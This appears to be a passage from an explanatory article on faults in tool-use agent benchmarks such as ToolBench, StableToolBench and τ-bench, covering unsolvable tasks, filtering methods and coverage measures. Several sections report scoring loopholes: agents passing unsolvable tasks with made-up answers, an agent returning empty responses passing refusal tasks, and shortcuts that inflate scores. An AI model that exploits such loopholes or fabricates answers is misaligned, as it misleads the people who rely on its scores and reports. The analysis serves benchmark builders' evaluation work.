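To test ChatGPT's judgements, Iskander and colleagues labelled 50 pairs from each training set themselves, after practising on the same 20 ToolBench pairs and discussing their differences. They measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.67 for specificity, 0.51 for coherence and 0.41 for solvability, so even people who had written the guidelines often disagreed about whether the APIs could handle a request.

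ChatGPT did badly when they simply asked it whether a request was specific enough. It agreed with the human labels 54% of the time, little better than tossing a coin. They therefore replaced three of the questions with easier tasks:

- For specificity, ChatGPT extracts each required value from the request or marks it as missing.
- For coherence, it decides whether each sentence follows naturally from the one before.
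- For parameter alignment, it extracts the values from the request and compares them with the arguments in the calls.

Agreement on specificity rose to 74%. Across the six criteria, agreement ranged from 70% to 90% on ToolBench and from 76% to 98% on ToolAlpaca. Some of the remaining mistakes are easy to spot. For example, ChatGPT flagged one request as incoherent even though its two parts fit together. A family thinking of moving to New York wants a list of property sales in one postcode and the sales history of an address in the same postcode.

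The published accuracy, precision and recall are enough to work out how many of the 50 samples the people and ChatGPT each flagged, though rounding leaves a small range of possible counts in one row.

| | People, 50 samples | ChatGPT, same samples | ChatGPT, whole training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench requests | 62% | 78% | 47.3% |
| ToolBench pairs | 82–88% | 88–94% | 84.0% |
| ToolAlpaca requests | 38% | 40% | 27.2% |
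| ToolAlpaca pairs | 58% | 70% | 44.8% |

ChatGPT flagged more than the people did in every row, which suggests that the figures for the whole training sets are too high. But they can't be corrected by simply scaling them down. If f is the true share of faulty items, r the share of faulty items that ChatGPT flags, and w the share of sound items that it flags by mistake, then

flagged share = r × f + w × (1 − f)

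For ToolBench requests, the sample gives r = 28/31, or 0.90, and w = 11/19, or 0.58. At those rates, ChatGPT would flag about 58% of a large set of requests even if every one were sound. It flagged only 47.3% of the training set, so the sample's error rates can't hold for that set. Most of the mismatch is in specificity, where ChatGPT flagged 60% of the sample and 20.4% of the training set. Either the sample was unusual or ChatGPT judged the two differently. The 47.3% and 84.0% are therefore rough estimates that could be too high or too low.

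### Training on the filtered data

A more practical way to test the flags is to remove the flagged pairs and see whether training on the rest produces a better agent. Iskander and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on subsets of 10,000 ToolBench pairs and Vicuna-7B on subsets of 2,000 ToolAlpaca pairs.

Another filter scores a training pair by how helpful it is as an example, instead of using the six criteria. It puts the pair into a prompt as the only example, has the untrained model answer seven hand-written requests, and measures how close the resulting calls are to the correct ones.

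| Training data | Pass rate, ToolBench | Pass rate, ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset | 35% | 48% |
| No fault flagged in the request | 49% | 52% |
| No fault flagged in the request or the calls | 52% | 54% |
| No fault flagged, and helpful as an example | 54% | 55% |
| Full original set (73,000 and 4,200 pairs) | 45% | 56% |

On ToolBench, 10,000 filtered pairs gave better results than 73,000 unfiltered ones. The ToolAlpaca results show the same trend among the subsets, but with only 100 test requests, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

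The ToolBench result is good evidence that the flags pick out something harmful, even if ChatGPT gets the total wrong. But part of the gain may have come from the filtered training data resembling the test more closely, because Iskander and colleagues had cleaned the ToolBench test requests using the same three request criteria.

### Faults in the test requests

That cleaning produced the best count of faults in ToolBench's test set, because people did it by hand. Five annotators read 674 of the 1,100 requests and found that 27.6% lacked necessary details, 21.5% were incoherent, and 32.7% asked for something the APIs couldn't do. The last figure excludes requests whose only problem was a missing value. If requests lacking necessary details also count as impossible, the impossible share was between 33% and 60%, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

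The annotators rewrote the faulty requests where they could and discarded 37.7% of the 674, which left 420. Rewriting can introduce new faults. One request combined a family film night with a question about programming languages. The annotators changed it to a request from someone who is learning to program and also wants to download a video from "www.youtube.com/?123abc". That doesn't look like a real video address, so the rewrite seems to have added an invented lookup value.

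*StableToolBench* used models for the same job. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 each read all 1,100 requests, along with the list of tools available for each. Their instructions were to reject a request if it contained invalid information, such as a bad email address, or left out something the agent would need. *StableToolBench* kept a request if "more than two" of the three models accepted it, which literally means all three.

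This left 765 requests, or 70%. The share varied widely between the six groups of the test set. In one single-tool group, 163 of 200 requests were judged solvable, but in one group that combines tools from the same category, only 106 of 200 were. People checked a sample of 100 judgements and found that Gemini Pro was right 82% of the time, GPT-4 Turbo 80% and Claude 2 71%. So some of the 765 requests are probably unsolvable, and some of the 335 rejected ones were probably solvable.

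The models' 70% is close to the 67% of requests that the human annotators thought the APIs could handle, although the criteria differed. Du and colleagues, who also removed requests that named an API or were too broad, kept 57%. All three reviews judged the wording of the requests, so most of the faults they found had been there since ChatGPT wrote the requests. For example, a request that never names the actor can't be solved even if every API is working.

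### APIs that stopped working

Other requests were sound when ChatGPT wrote them but became impossible later. The evidence for this is often the StableToolBench scan, which called each of ToolBench's 16,464 APIs once and used a program to sort the results by keywords in the responses. Only 44.4% of the calls succeeded.

| Result | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worked | 7,311 | 44.4% |
| Error in processing the local documentation | 4,247 | 25.8% |
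| Could not connect | 2,426 | 14.7% |
| Not authorised | 1,058 | 6.4% |
| Parameters had changed | 591 | 3.6% |
| API not found | 583 | 3.5% |
| Other | 248 | 1.5% |

The largest group of failures came from mistakes in how software had processed ToolBench's stored documentation, not from changes to the APIs. StableToolBench later fixed these mistakes. If all the affected calls had then worked, the success rate would have been 70%. Some of the smaller groups are also uncertain. If GPT-4 Turbo wrote a call badly, the error message could contain the word "parameter", and the program would then record a changed parameter.

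Qin and colleagues trained ToolLLaMA on ToolBench and reported a 57% pass rate on one single-tool group using their tree search. When StableToolBench repeated the test months later, the pass rate had fallen to 34%. Dead APIs probably explain part of the drop, but ToolBench's scoring was also unreliable.

StableToolBench replaces the live APIs with a server that handles each call in up to three steps:

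1. It looks for an identical call in a cache of about 165,000 saved responses. The API and all the arguments must match.
2. If there is none, it tries the real API.
3. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo makes up a response from the documentation and up to five saved examples of real calls.

The server saves any new response, so a repeated call gets the same answer. The cache covered about 97% of calls from agents whose earlier runs had helped fill it, and 76% to 91% of calls from newer models.

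The team tested the server by switching off half of the working tools. GPT-4's score with the tree search went from 69.7% to 69.9%, so scores are stable, but the simulated answers could still be wrong. The simulator is instructed to leave the error field empty and return useful content, so it can give a normal-looking answer to a request with invented values that the real API would reject.

### Two further filters

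*SEAL* (Kim, Jagmohan and Vempaty, 2024), a test suite built from five older benchmarks, filtered ToolBench's single-tool training requests using their recorded solutions. It removed a request if the solver had given up or called a function that didn't exist, no matching API was available, or a program couldn't read the arguments. This left 40,399 of the 72,783 requests.

Kim and colleagues describe the problem as one of unsolvable queries, but the 44% loss does not measure the fault rate. ChatGPT may also have failed on solvable requests, and the filter keeps an impossible request if ChatGPT made valid calls and still produced an answer.

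Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *CodeTool*, found more problems in the 765 requests that StableToolBench had kept. They were testing an agent that calls tools by writing Python code, and some of its requests failed even when it made the same calls as the agents in the original experiments. They removed a task for any of three reasons:

- The parameters that StableToolBench used for an API contradicted its documentation, so an agent that followed the documentation couldn't call it.
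- The call had once returned a useful response, but the cache held only a piece of text that didn't help.
- The cache had no response to the call, and the real API was gone, restricted or useless.

The first problem could have been in the original documentation or arisen when the API changed. The other two come from later attempts to preserve a set of live services, not from how ChatGPT wrote the request.

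| Group | Original test set | StableToolBench | CodeTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tool | 600 | 474 (79%) | 371 (62%) |
| Several tools, same category | 400 | 230 (58%) | 192 (48%) |
| Several tools, same collection | 100 | 61 (61%) | 17 (17%) |
| All | 1,100 | 765 (70%) | 580 (53%) |

The filter removed 44 of the 61 remaining requests in the collection group, leaving 17, too few for the group's results to mean much. Two of the models that Lu and colleagues tested scored 59% and 79% on those 17, a difference of about three and a half requests.

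### How unsolvable tasks raised scores

Unsolvable tasks normally lower an agent's score, but in ToolBench they could raise it. Qin and colleagues wanted to reward an agent for recognizing that a request was impossible, so ChatGPT first judges whether the request is solvable, and the standard for passing depends on its answer. The appendix to their paper and the later StableToolBench paper describe the standard for unsolvable requests differently.

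| What the agent does | Qin and colleagues | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up or refuses | pass | pass |
| Claims success with a made-up answer | fail | pass |
| Meets the request after all | pass | pass |

The difference is important because language models often make up answers. Suppose that 30% of requests are unsolvable, and that an agent solves 20% of the others, which is 14% of all requests. Under the rule in the StableToolBench paper, it also passes every unsolvable request, for a total of 44%. Under the rule in the appendix, if it makes up answers to half of the unsolvable requests, it passes only the other half, for a total of 29%. Under both rules, more than half of its score comes from unsolvable requests.

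Two ToolBench authors, Qin and Shihao Liang, also worked on StableToolBench, so StableToolBench's description is unlikely to be a misunderstanding. The scoring program may have been cruder than the procedure described in the appendix.

Under the rules in the appendix, an agent can also pass a solvable request by giving up, if it has tried all the APIs and got nothing useful. This is fair to the agent, which can't control whether a service is down, but it means that some requests count as passed because the APIs failed.

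A bigger problem was that ChatGPT was inconsistent about which requests were solvable. StableToolBench ran GPT-3.5 six times on the same 200 single-tool requests, three with step-by-step reasoning and three with the tree search.

| | Step-by-step reasoning | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Requests judged unsolvable | 23 to 40 | 54 to 68 |
| Answers judged to solve the request | 16 to 20 | 17 to 22 |
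| Pass rate | 31.5% to 37.5% | 46.5% to 55.0% |

The tree search solved about the same number of requests. Its large apparent advantage came mainly from ChatGPT calling more requests unsolvable, even though the requests were identical. In one tree search run, 101 of the 200 requests passed, but ChatGPT judged only 17 of the answers to be solutions.

Qin and colleagues found that ChatGPT's pass decisions agreed with people's 87.1% of the time. In a smaller check by the StableToolBench team, GPT-3.5 judged solvability correctly in 65% of cases and answers correctly in 68%. The samples and instructions differed, but the StableToolBench results fit the unstable counts better.

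StableToolBench removes the incentive by fixing the list of solvable requests in advance and grading only the answers. A solved request scores 1, an unclear case 0.5 and an unsolved one 0. Under these rules, the tree search still beat step-by-step reasoning for GPT-3.5, by 63.0% to 46.6%, so the old scoring doesn't fully explain its advantage. The judge is now GPT-4 Turbo, whose grades matched people's on 74% of a sample of 50 answers. Lu and colleagues found its grading unstable and rewrote the instructions so that a partial answer counts as unclear. Their scores can't be compared with earlier ones, even on the same requests.

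### Who still uses these tasks

Several papers from 2026 report results on the filtered test set. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* uses the 765 requests unchanged. *ToolOmni* tests on ToolBench and reports the pass rate for solvable requests, with GPT-5 Mini as the judge. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* uses 764 requests, but follows CodeTool in correcting parameters that don't match the server. It also scores the calls against recorded answers instead of using a model judge.

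*Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) compares ways of writing tool data more compactly, using 330 requests that it describes as confirmed to be answerable. Three of StableToolBench's six groups also total 330 requests (163, 106 and 61), so the confirmation was probably the three models' vote. CodeTool's filter kept only 240 requests in those groups. If the other 90 are still broken, even a perfect agent would score at most 73%.

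Kutschka and Geiger tested five model configurations, which scored between 20.0% and 33.6% with the standard data format. Broken tasks have less effect on their main comparison, between data formats, because each model gets the same requests in every format. They are a bigger problem if 33.6% is taken as the share of realistic requests that the model can handle.

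## How are unsolvable tasks filtered out?

Builders usually apply several filters, starting with those that need the least compute, so that the more demanding ones have fewer tasks to check. *AgentEvolver* (2025), a system that generates its own training tasks, first compares the words of each new task with those of earlier ones and drops near-copies. It later tests the reference solutions by running them, which removes tasks whose solution the generator probably made up.

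The filters catch different faults. Suppose a library's system has two functions. `listLoans` returns the user's loans with their identifiers, titles and due dates, and `renewLoan` takes a loan identifier and a new due date. The user has borrowed two novels, *Emma* (L7) and *Middlemarch* (L8), both due on 12 March 2027. A generator might produce any of these faulty tasks:

| Request | Fault | Cheapest filter likely to catch it |
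|---|---|---|
| Renew *Emma* until 9 April 2027. | The reference solution calls `extendLoan`, which doesn't exist. | name rules |
| Renew *Emma* until 9 April 2027 and post me a copy of *Persuasion*. | No function posts books. | a model judge |
| Renew *Dracula* until 9 April 2027. | The user hasn't borrowed it. | running the reference solution |
| Renew my novel until 9 April 2027. | Both loans fit, but the success check accepts only L7. | an independent solver |
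| Renew *Emma* until 9 April 2027. | The reference solution renews L8, and the success check expects that. | an independent solver |

### Rules and model judges

A rule check is a program that compares the recorded calls with the tool catalogue. It checks that each function exists, that each call has every required argument, and that each argument has the right type. This takes almost no time and would always catch `extendLoan`. But the program would accept `renewLoan("L99", "2027-04-09")`, because L99 has the right format even though no such loan exists. It also doesn't process the request, so it can't detect that the user wants a book sent by post.

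A model judge can read the request alongside the documentation and notice that no function posts books, but it makes mistakes. When Iskander and colleagues tested ChatGPT on ToolBench, it caught 78% of the requests that people considered unsolvable, and 70% of its flags were correct. Suppose a builder uses this judge on 1,000 tasks, of which 180 are unsolvable:

- The judge catches 0.78 × 180 ≈ 140 of the unsolvable tasks.
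- Those 140 are 70% of its flags, so it flags about 200 tasks, including 60 good ones.
- The builder keeps 800 tasks, and 40 of them are unsolvable.

The unsolvable share falls from 18% to 5%, and the builder loses about 7% of the good tasks.

These error rates come from a small sample of 50 labelled pairs. The published figures fit only one set of counts, in which people found nine pairs unsolvable, and ChatGPT caught seven of those and wrongly flagged three others. With only nine unsolvable pairs, the true catch rate could plausibly lie between about 45% and 94%. On ToolAlpaca, ChatGPT caught only half of the unsolvable requests. This ChatGPT was a version of GPT-3.5, and a current model would probably do better.

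The 70% also depends on how many of the generated tasks are unsolvable. If a better generator wrote only 50 unsolvable tasks in 1,000, the same judge would catch about 39 of them and, at the same false-alarm rate, flag about 70 solvable ones. Nearly two thirds of its flags would then be wrong, so using the judge may do more harm than good, even if it helps with a poorer generator.

*Meta-Task* (2026), which generates command-line tasks for agents, has a judge read complete solution attempts rather than the tasks alone, so a solver must produce those attempts first. The paper argues that a judge that can't see a task being carried out raises false alarms and misses real problems.

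### Votes among judges

A builder can also ask several models to judge each task and combine their verdicts. The table shows the results of different voting rules on the same 1,000 tasks, assuming that each judge has the error rates above and that their errors are independent.

| The builder rejects a task if | Unsolvable tasks left | Good tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| a single judge flags it | 40 | 60 |
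| any of three judges flags it | 2 | 167 |
| at least two of three flag it | 23 | 13 |
| all three flag it | 95 | 0 |

A majority vote of three judges removes more of the unsolvable tasks than a single judge does, and fewer of the good ones. Rejecting every task that at least one of the three judges flags removes nearly all the unsolvable tasks, but also a fifth of the good ones.

Real judges don't make their mistakes independently, because they use the same documentation and often were trained on similar text. If the library's documentation wrongly listed postal delivery among the functions, all three judges would probably repeat the error. If the judges always made the same mistakes, a vote would be no more accurate than a single judge.

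Another way to improve a judge is to give it more to compare. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts a task's request, reference solution, success check and software set-up into one prompt and has a model look for contradictions between them. On 50 bioinformatics tasks that experts had already re-examined, five models together found 20 of the 24 problems the experts had corrected, and the audit cost less than $15. The models also reported other problems, but the paper does not establish how many were real, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

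### Running the reference solution

Running the recorded calls shows that the *Dracula* task is unsolvable, because there is no such loan for `renewLoan` to renew. But calls can run without errors and still do the wrong thing, so the SynthAPI pipeline of Szot and colleagues also requires the success check to fail on the starting data and pass after the reference program has run.

The first condition ensures that an agent can't pass by doing nothing. It also excludes tasks where the agent should change nothing, such as refusing a refund that the shop's policy forbids, unless the check also examines the agent's reply. SynthAPI avoids most such tasks by prompting only for instructions to act, not questions.

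Meeting the second condition proves that the app's public functions can reach at least one state that the check accepts, because the program may change the data only through those functions. The condition can also expose a mismatch between the check and the program. If the check requires a new due date on *Emma* and the program renews *Middlemarch*, the task fails the condition. τ-bench has no protection against such mismatches, because its target state comes from running the reference solution, so even a wrong solution matches it. SynthAPI's protection is only partial, because the same model writes both the check and the program, and it is given the check when it writes the program.

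Neither condition proves that the request contains enough information. The task "Renew my novel until 9 April 2027" passes easily:

1. The check looks for a due date of 9 April on *Emma*. The book is due on 12 March, so the check fails on the starting data, as it should.
2. The program runs `renewLoan("L7", "2027-04-09")`. The model that wrote it could see the whole database and simply chose L7.
3. The check now finds the new date and passes.

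The two conditions involve v, π and B but not the request, so both would still hold if the builder replaced the request with unrelated text, such as "Good morning", and changed nothing else.

They also test the check on only two states of the data. A check that accepted any loan due on 9 April would satisfy both conditions but would also pass an agent that renewed the wrong book. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, uses tests that fail before the reference fix and pass after it, and wrong fixes have still passed. *UTBoost* (2025) found that SWE-bench's scoring program had accepted 64 wrong fixes in one version of the benchmark and 79 in another because it failed to read many of the test results.

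### What a solver filter discards

An independent solver receives only the request and the tools, as a tested agent would. If it completes the task, the request probably contains enough information. A failure is harder to interpret, because the task may be faulty or just difficult.

If the solver never passes an unsolvable task, the filter removes all 180 bad tasks from the same set of 1,000. It also discards any good task that the solver fails to complete. A solver that completes half of the 820 good tasks loses 410 of them, while a stronger one that completes 95% loses only 41, fewer than the 60 lost by the model judge. However, those 41 are mostly the hardest tasks.

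Szot and colleagues discarded the tasks that GLM-5.2 never completed. They could accept losing these tasks because they only needed successful runs as training examples. A benchmark filtered in the same way couldn't show whether a better model can solve tasks that GLM-5.2 can't.

Discarding tasks that a solver fails still makes sense if many of them are faulty. *SPARQ* (2025), which generates reasoning problems, found that problems were more likely to be invalid when a solver reached the intended answer less often. However, it judged a problem valid if Gemini 2.5 Flash also reached the intended answer. Sound problems that were too hard for both models would have counted as invalid, so the link is probably weaker than it looks.

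Filters can remove tasks that share a particular structure. *InfoSynth* (2026), which generates coding problems, reports no strong bias in which topics survive its filters. But the filters did remove problems that combine several closely connected constraints, because the generator often couldn't write consistent tests for them. In multi-tool tasks, the equivalent loss would be long chains in which each call restricts the next.

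How much variety a filter removes also depends on the model. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), automatic filtering made the tasks less varied with Llama-3.1-8B but left the mix much the same with the 70-billion-parameter version. The paper attributes this to the smaller model writing more bad tasks, which the filter removes. Even a filter that preserves the mix of tasks can still remove the hardest ones of each kind.

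A consistent bias can also let a solver pass an ambiguous task. Given "Renew my novel", a solver that always picks the first loan in the list renews L7 and passes every time. If the same model wrote the task, it may have picked L7 for the same reason. The filter then keeps the faulty task, and an agent fails it by renewing L8 or sensibly asking which novel the user means.

### Attempts, hints and other solvers

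Giving the solver several attempts saves some of the hard tasks. If it succeeds with probability q each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

A hard task with q = 0.2 passes the filter 20% of the time if the solver gets one attempt and 59% of the time if it gets four. Extra attempts also let through more ambiguous tasks. A solver that picks one of the two novels at random has q = 0.5, so the faulty task passes 94% of the time with four attempts.

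The failed attempts can distinguish the two cases, but the pass rate alone can't. If the solver renewed *Middlemarch* in every failed attempt, the problem is in the request. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends inspecting unusual results of this kind. Agents that keep failing an easy task may be facing an impossible one, and agents that succeed only on difficult tasks may have found a shortcut.

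Hints are another way to keep hard tasks. Keren and colleagues show their solver the reference calls in shuffled order with some arguments hidden, so it has less planning to do. But a hint may supply information missing from the request. If it reveals the argument L7, the solver can complete "Renew my novel" even though the user never identified the book.

A builder can also use several models and keep a task if any of them completes it. This reduces the influence of any one model's tendencies, but it still discards tasks that are too hard for all of them. Like extra attempts, using more models also gives ambiguous tasks more chances to pass.

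For some tasks, a conventional program can check solvability instead of a model. *Anchor* (2026) generates planning tasks with constraints on things like suppliers and factory capacity, and a constraint solver searches for a plan that satisfies them all. The pipeline produced 300 tasks in about 11 minutes and rejected 732 sets of parameters, 457 with the solver and the rest in earlier checks. The solver averaged 5.9 seconds on hard tasks and 0.04 seconds on easy ones, but difficulty didn't cause it to reject solvable tasks. The method needs a complete mathematical description of the task, which most requests to an assistant don't have, and it doesn't check the wording of the request.

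### What people find in generated questions

Human reviewers can judge whether a request makes sense and repair a faulty task instead of discarding it. Their time is expensive, so builders often have them read only a sample.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) deliberately includes unsolvable questions to test whether models recognize when not to call a tool. These make up 2,357 of the benchmark's 3,652 questions. In some, the user leaves out a required value, and the model should ask for it. In others, none of the tools can help, and the model should say so. Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model, wrote both kinds by altering existing questions or starting from a tool's description.

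The reviewers read 50 questions of each kind. They found no faults in those with a missing value, but nine in those that no tool could answer:

- Four referred to something that the question had never introduced.
- Three could be partly answered without a tool.
- Two used vague terms instead of specific values.

The difference probably arises because Mixtral had less to do for the questions with a missing value. A program chose which value to remove, and Mixtral only had to rewrite the sentence. For the others, Mixtral had to write a question that was close to a tool's purpose but that the tool couldn't handle.

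Nine of the 100 questions were faulty, so 91% were sound. The paper gives 82% in one place, which is the rate for the second kind of question alone, and 92% in another. A sample of 50 can also miss rare faults. None of the sampled questions could be answered with the tool provided, but Ross and colleagues report that Mixtral very occasionally wrote such a question. If 2% of the questions had this fault, a sample of 50 would miss it more than a third of the time.

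Reviewers inspected a new sample of questions after each change to the prompts and used the faults they found to guide the next change. This makes good use of their time, since one improvement to a prompt affects thousands of questions, but it doesn't remove the faulty questions that the final prompts still produce.

### Hand-written tasks fail too

People wrote the requests in τ-bench, and many of them are faulty. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every task in the benchmark's two domains and found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones lacked necessary detail. One has the same fault as "Renew my novel": it has the user pay with "the credit card" when two are on file, and the success check accepts only one of them.

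Some reference solutions were also wrong. One exchanges a product for an identical one, which the shop's rules forbid. Another gives a passenger a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the airline's policy allows this only if the passenger changes or cancels the booking. A third books flights for Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson instead of Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson. An agent that does these tasks correctly is marked as failing. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such errors limited scores to roughly 70% in the airline domain and 92% in retail. The retail tasks may have fewer errors because τ-bench's builders had already checked them for faults using repeated runs.

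They corrected the tasks and tested three models on both versions, with these average scores over three runs:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first on the airline tasks, so the faults affected the ranking as well as the scores. Part of the gain may come from the longer instructions, which could make sound tasks easier too. Some of the corrections wouldn't change any score by themselves. For example, one removes flight searches from a reference solution, but the state check ignores searches because they don't alter the database.

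A cleaned airline set on Princeton's *Benchmark* page removes the faulty tasks instead of repairing them, leaving 26 of the 50. Reasons for exclusion include requests for flights on dates that have already passed.

Other airline tasks are too easy to pass. In 38% of all the airline tasks, the user wants something that the policy forbids, and the correct result is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that returns empty responses passes all of these, so it outscores an agent based on GPT-4o, which scores 35%. SynthAPI's first condition would have excluded such tasks, but a benchmark without them couldn't test whether an agent refuses when it should. Checking the agent's reply for a refusal would allow the benchmark to keep these tasks without passing an agent that returns empty responses.

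τ-bench is not unusual. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found seven with tasks that were impossible or allowed shortcuts, and seven whose success checks could give the wrong result. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer programs, 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser no longer worked because websites had changed. This lowered one agent's measured success on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

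Repeated review can still miss faulty tasks. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports widespread errors in part of BIRD, a benchmark of database questions, even though two people had annotated the data independently and an expert had reviewed it. Nine subject experts helped review ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, over several rounds. Tu and colleagues' models then found 12 faults that the benchmark's authors confirmed. In one task, the instruction tells the agent to analyse one file of heart recordings, but the reference solution reads a different file. Each part looks fine by itself, so a reviewer has to compare the file names to notice the problem.

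## How is coverage measured?

A set of sound tasks can still test very little if most of them need the same few tools. How much a set covers depends on what the builder counts:

- the tools that the tasks use
- the combinations of tools that occur in the same task, in any order
- the ordered tool sequences
- the argument values, such as cities and dates
- the wording of the requests

A high score on one of these measures is weak evidence of a high score on the others. For example, a set of requests can use every tool without combining any. *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) generated test scenarios from the documentation of seven MCP servers. The scenarios for Redis, a data store, used all 47 of its tools but averaged only 1.3 tools each, so most of them covered no combination of tools.

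### Five measures on four tasks

Suppose a vet's practice has six tools. Three of them only read data (`find_pet`, `find_slot` and `get_bill`), and three change something (`book_visit`, `cancel_visit` and `send_message`). A builder has four tasks:

| Task | Request | Tool sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book Biscuit a check-up next week. | `find_pet`, `find_slot`, `book_visit` |
| 2 | Book Olive's vaccination for a Friday. | `find_pet`, `find_slot`, `book_visit` |
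| 3 | Book Pepper a dental check and text me the time. | `find_pet`, `find_slot`, `book_visit`, `send_message` |
| 4 | Text me Biscuit's last bill. | `find_pet`, `get_bill`, `send_message` |

The simplest measure is the share of tools used. If the catalogue has N tools and the tasks use U of them,

tool share = U / N

Coverage here is 5/6 because no task cancels a visit. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies this formula to the calls that agents make during testing. *WEFT* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2026) computes coverage for each MCP server, after dropping any tool sequence that repeats or is contained in another.

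The same idea works for pairs. If P different pairs of tools occur together in at least one task,

pair share = P / (N(N − 1)/2)

Six tools form 15 pairs. Tasks 1 and 2 contain the same three pairs, task 3 adds three more, and task 4 adds two, so the pair share is 8/15.

Both shares count a tool or pair that occurs once the same as one that occurs in every task. The entropy of the tool frequencies measures how evenly the tasks use the tools. If pᵢ is the share of all calls that go to tool i,

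H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

H is 0 if every call goes to one tool, and log₂ N if all N tools get the same number of calls. The four tasks make 13 calls, of which the six tools receive 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0. This gives H = 2.20. Dividing by the maximum, log₂ 6, gives 0.85.

None of these measures takes account of order. The type-token ratio does. Linguists use it to compare the number of different words in a text with the total number. Keren and colleagues apply it to n-grams, which here are runs of n consecutive tool names:

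TTRₙ = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

The four tasks contain nine runs of two tools, of which five are distinct, so TTR₂ = 5/9 ≈ 0.56. Keren and colleagues average this ratio over run lengths from n = 2 to n = 6.

They also use a weighted edit distance, which is the lowest total cost of turning one tool sequence into another. Adding or removing a tool costs 1. The cost of replacing a tool depends on how similar the two tools are:

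- 0.33 if both read or both write, and their names start with the same word
- 0.66 if both read or both write, but their names start differently
- 1 if one reads and the other writes

Turning task 1 into task 4 means replacing `find_slot` with `get_bill` and `book_visit` with `send_message`. Each replacement adds 0.66, so the distance is 1.32. The average distance over all six pairs of tasks is 1.05.

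Suppose the builder changes only task 2. The builder could swap its first two calls, so that the solver finds a slot before it finds the pet, or replace the task with "Cancel Olive's visit and text me a confirmation", which uses `find_pet`, `cancel_visit` and `send_message`.

| Measure | Original set | Task 2 reordered | Task 2 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool share | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Pair share | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
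| Entropy (normalized) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| TTR₂ | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Average weighted edit distance | 1.05 | 1.33 | 1.38 |

Replacing the task improves every measure. Reordering its steps improves only the two measures that depend on order, but by almost as much. This change is trivial because finding a pet and finding a slot don't depend on each other, so an agent does the same work in either order. A builder who relied on the type-token ratio would have no reason to prefer the new cancellation task to the reordered one.

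The type-token ratio also depends on the size of the set. If the builder added an exact copy of all four tasks, the set would still contain five different two-tool runs, but TTR₂ would fall from 5/9 to 5/18. Longer tasks can also lower the ratio. In the retail tasks that Keren and colleagues generated, the number of different two-tool runs rose from 65 to 127, but TTR₂ fell from 0.15 to 0.12 because the sequences were more than twice as long as in the original benchmark.

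The result also depends on which calls the builder counts. Many reference solutions in τ-bench leave out lookups. In the corrected airline tasks, Keren and colleagues found 20 different two-tool runs in the reference solutions. They found 41 in the same tasks when they used the shortest successful agent attempt at each one instead. Comparing two benchmarks on this measure is therefore fair only if both record the same kinds of call.

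### Why full coverage is out of reach

A catalogue of 250 tools has 31,125 pairs (250 × 249 / 2) and 2,573,000 sets of three (250 × 249 × 248 / 6). Five tools form ten pairs and ten sets of three, so a benchmark of 104 tasks that each use five different tools can cover at most 1,040 of each.

| | In the catalogue | Most that 104 tasks can cover | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 250 | 250 | 100% |
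| Pairs, any order | 31,125 | 1,040 | 3.3% |
| Pairs of consecutive calls, in order | 62,250 | 416 | 0.7% |
| Sets of three, any order | 2,573,000 | 1,040 | 0.04% |

The same benchmark could therefore have coverage of 100% or 0.04%. Covering every pair of tools would take at least 3,113 tasks of this size, and covering every set of three would take at least 257,300. Fewer tasks would be needed if each used more tools, because a task with ten tools contains 45 pairs, but few users need ten different tools for one request.

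### Counting only plausible combinations

Covering all 31,125 pairs would be a bad goal even if it were feasible, because most of them have no sensible use. It is better to measure coverage as a share of the plausible combinations, but nobody has a list of those, so the builder has to estimate how many there are.

One way to estimate how many pairs are plausible is to have a reviewer judge a random sample. If the reviewer finds a believable use for 15 of 300 sampled pairs, about 5% of all pairs are plausible, or roughly 1,560. If the benchmark's 1,040 pairs are all plausible too, it covers 67% of the plausible pairs, compared with 3.3% of all pairs. But with a sample of 300, the true number of plausible pairs could easily be from 950 to 2,500, so coverage could be as low as 41% or nearly complete. The estimate also depends on how generous the reviewer is.

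Keren and colleagues made a similar estimate for whole sequences. They drew sequences of airline tools at random and had a language model judge whether each could solve a realistic request. The model accepted 6.7% of them. This figure and the others from the same experiment would fit samples of 30 sequences. If so, the model accepted only two, and the true share might be anywhere from 1% to 22%. The airline domain has 14 tools, which allow about 105 million sequences of seven calls. If 6.7% of those are plausible, there are about 7 million plausible sequences, while the benchmark has 50 airline tasks.

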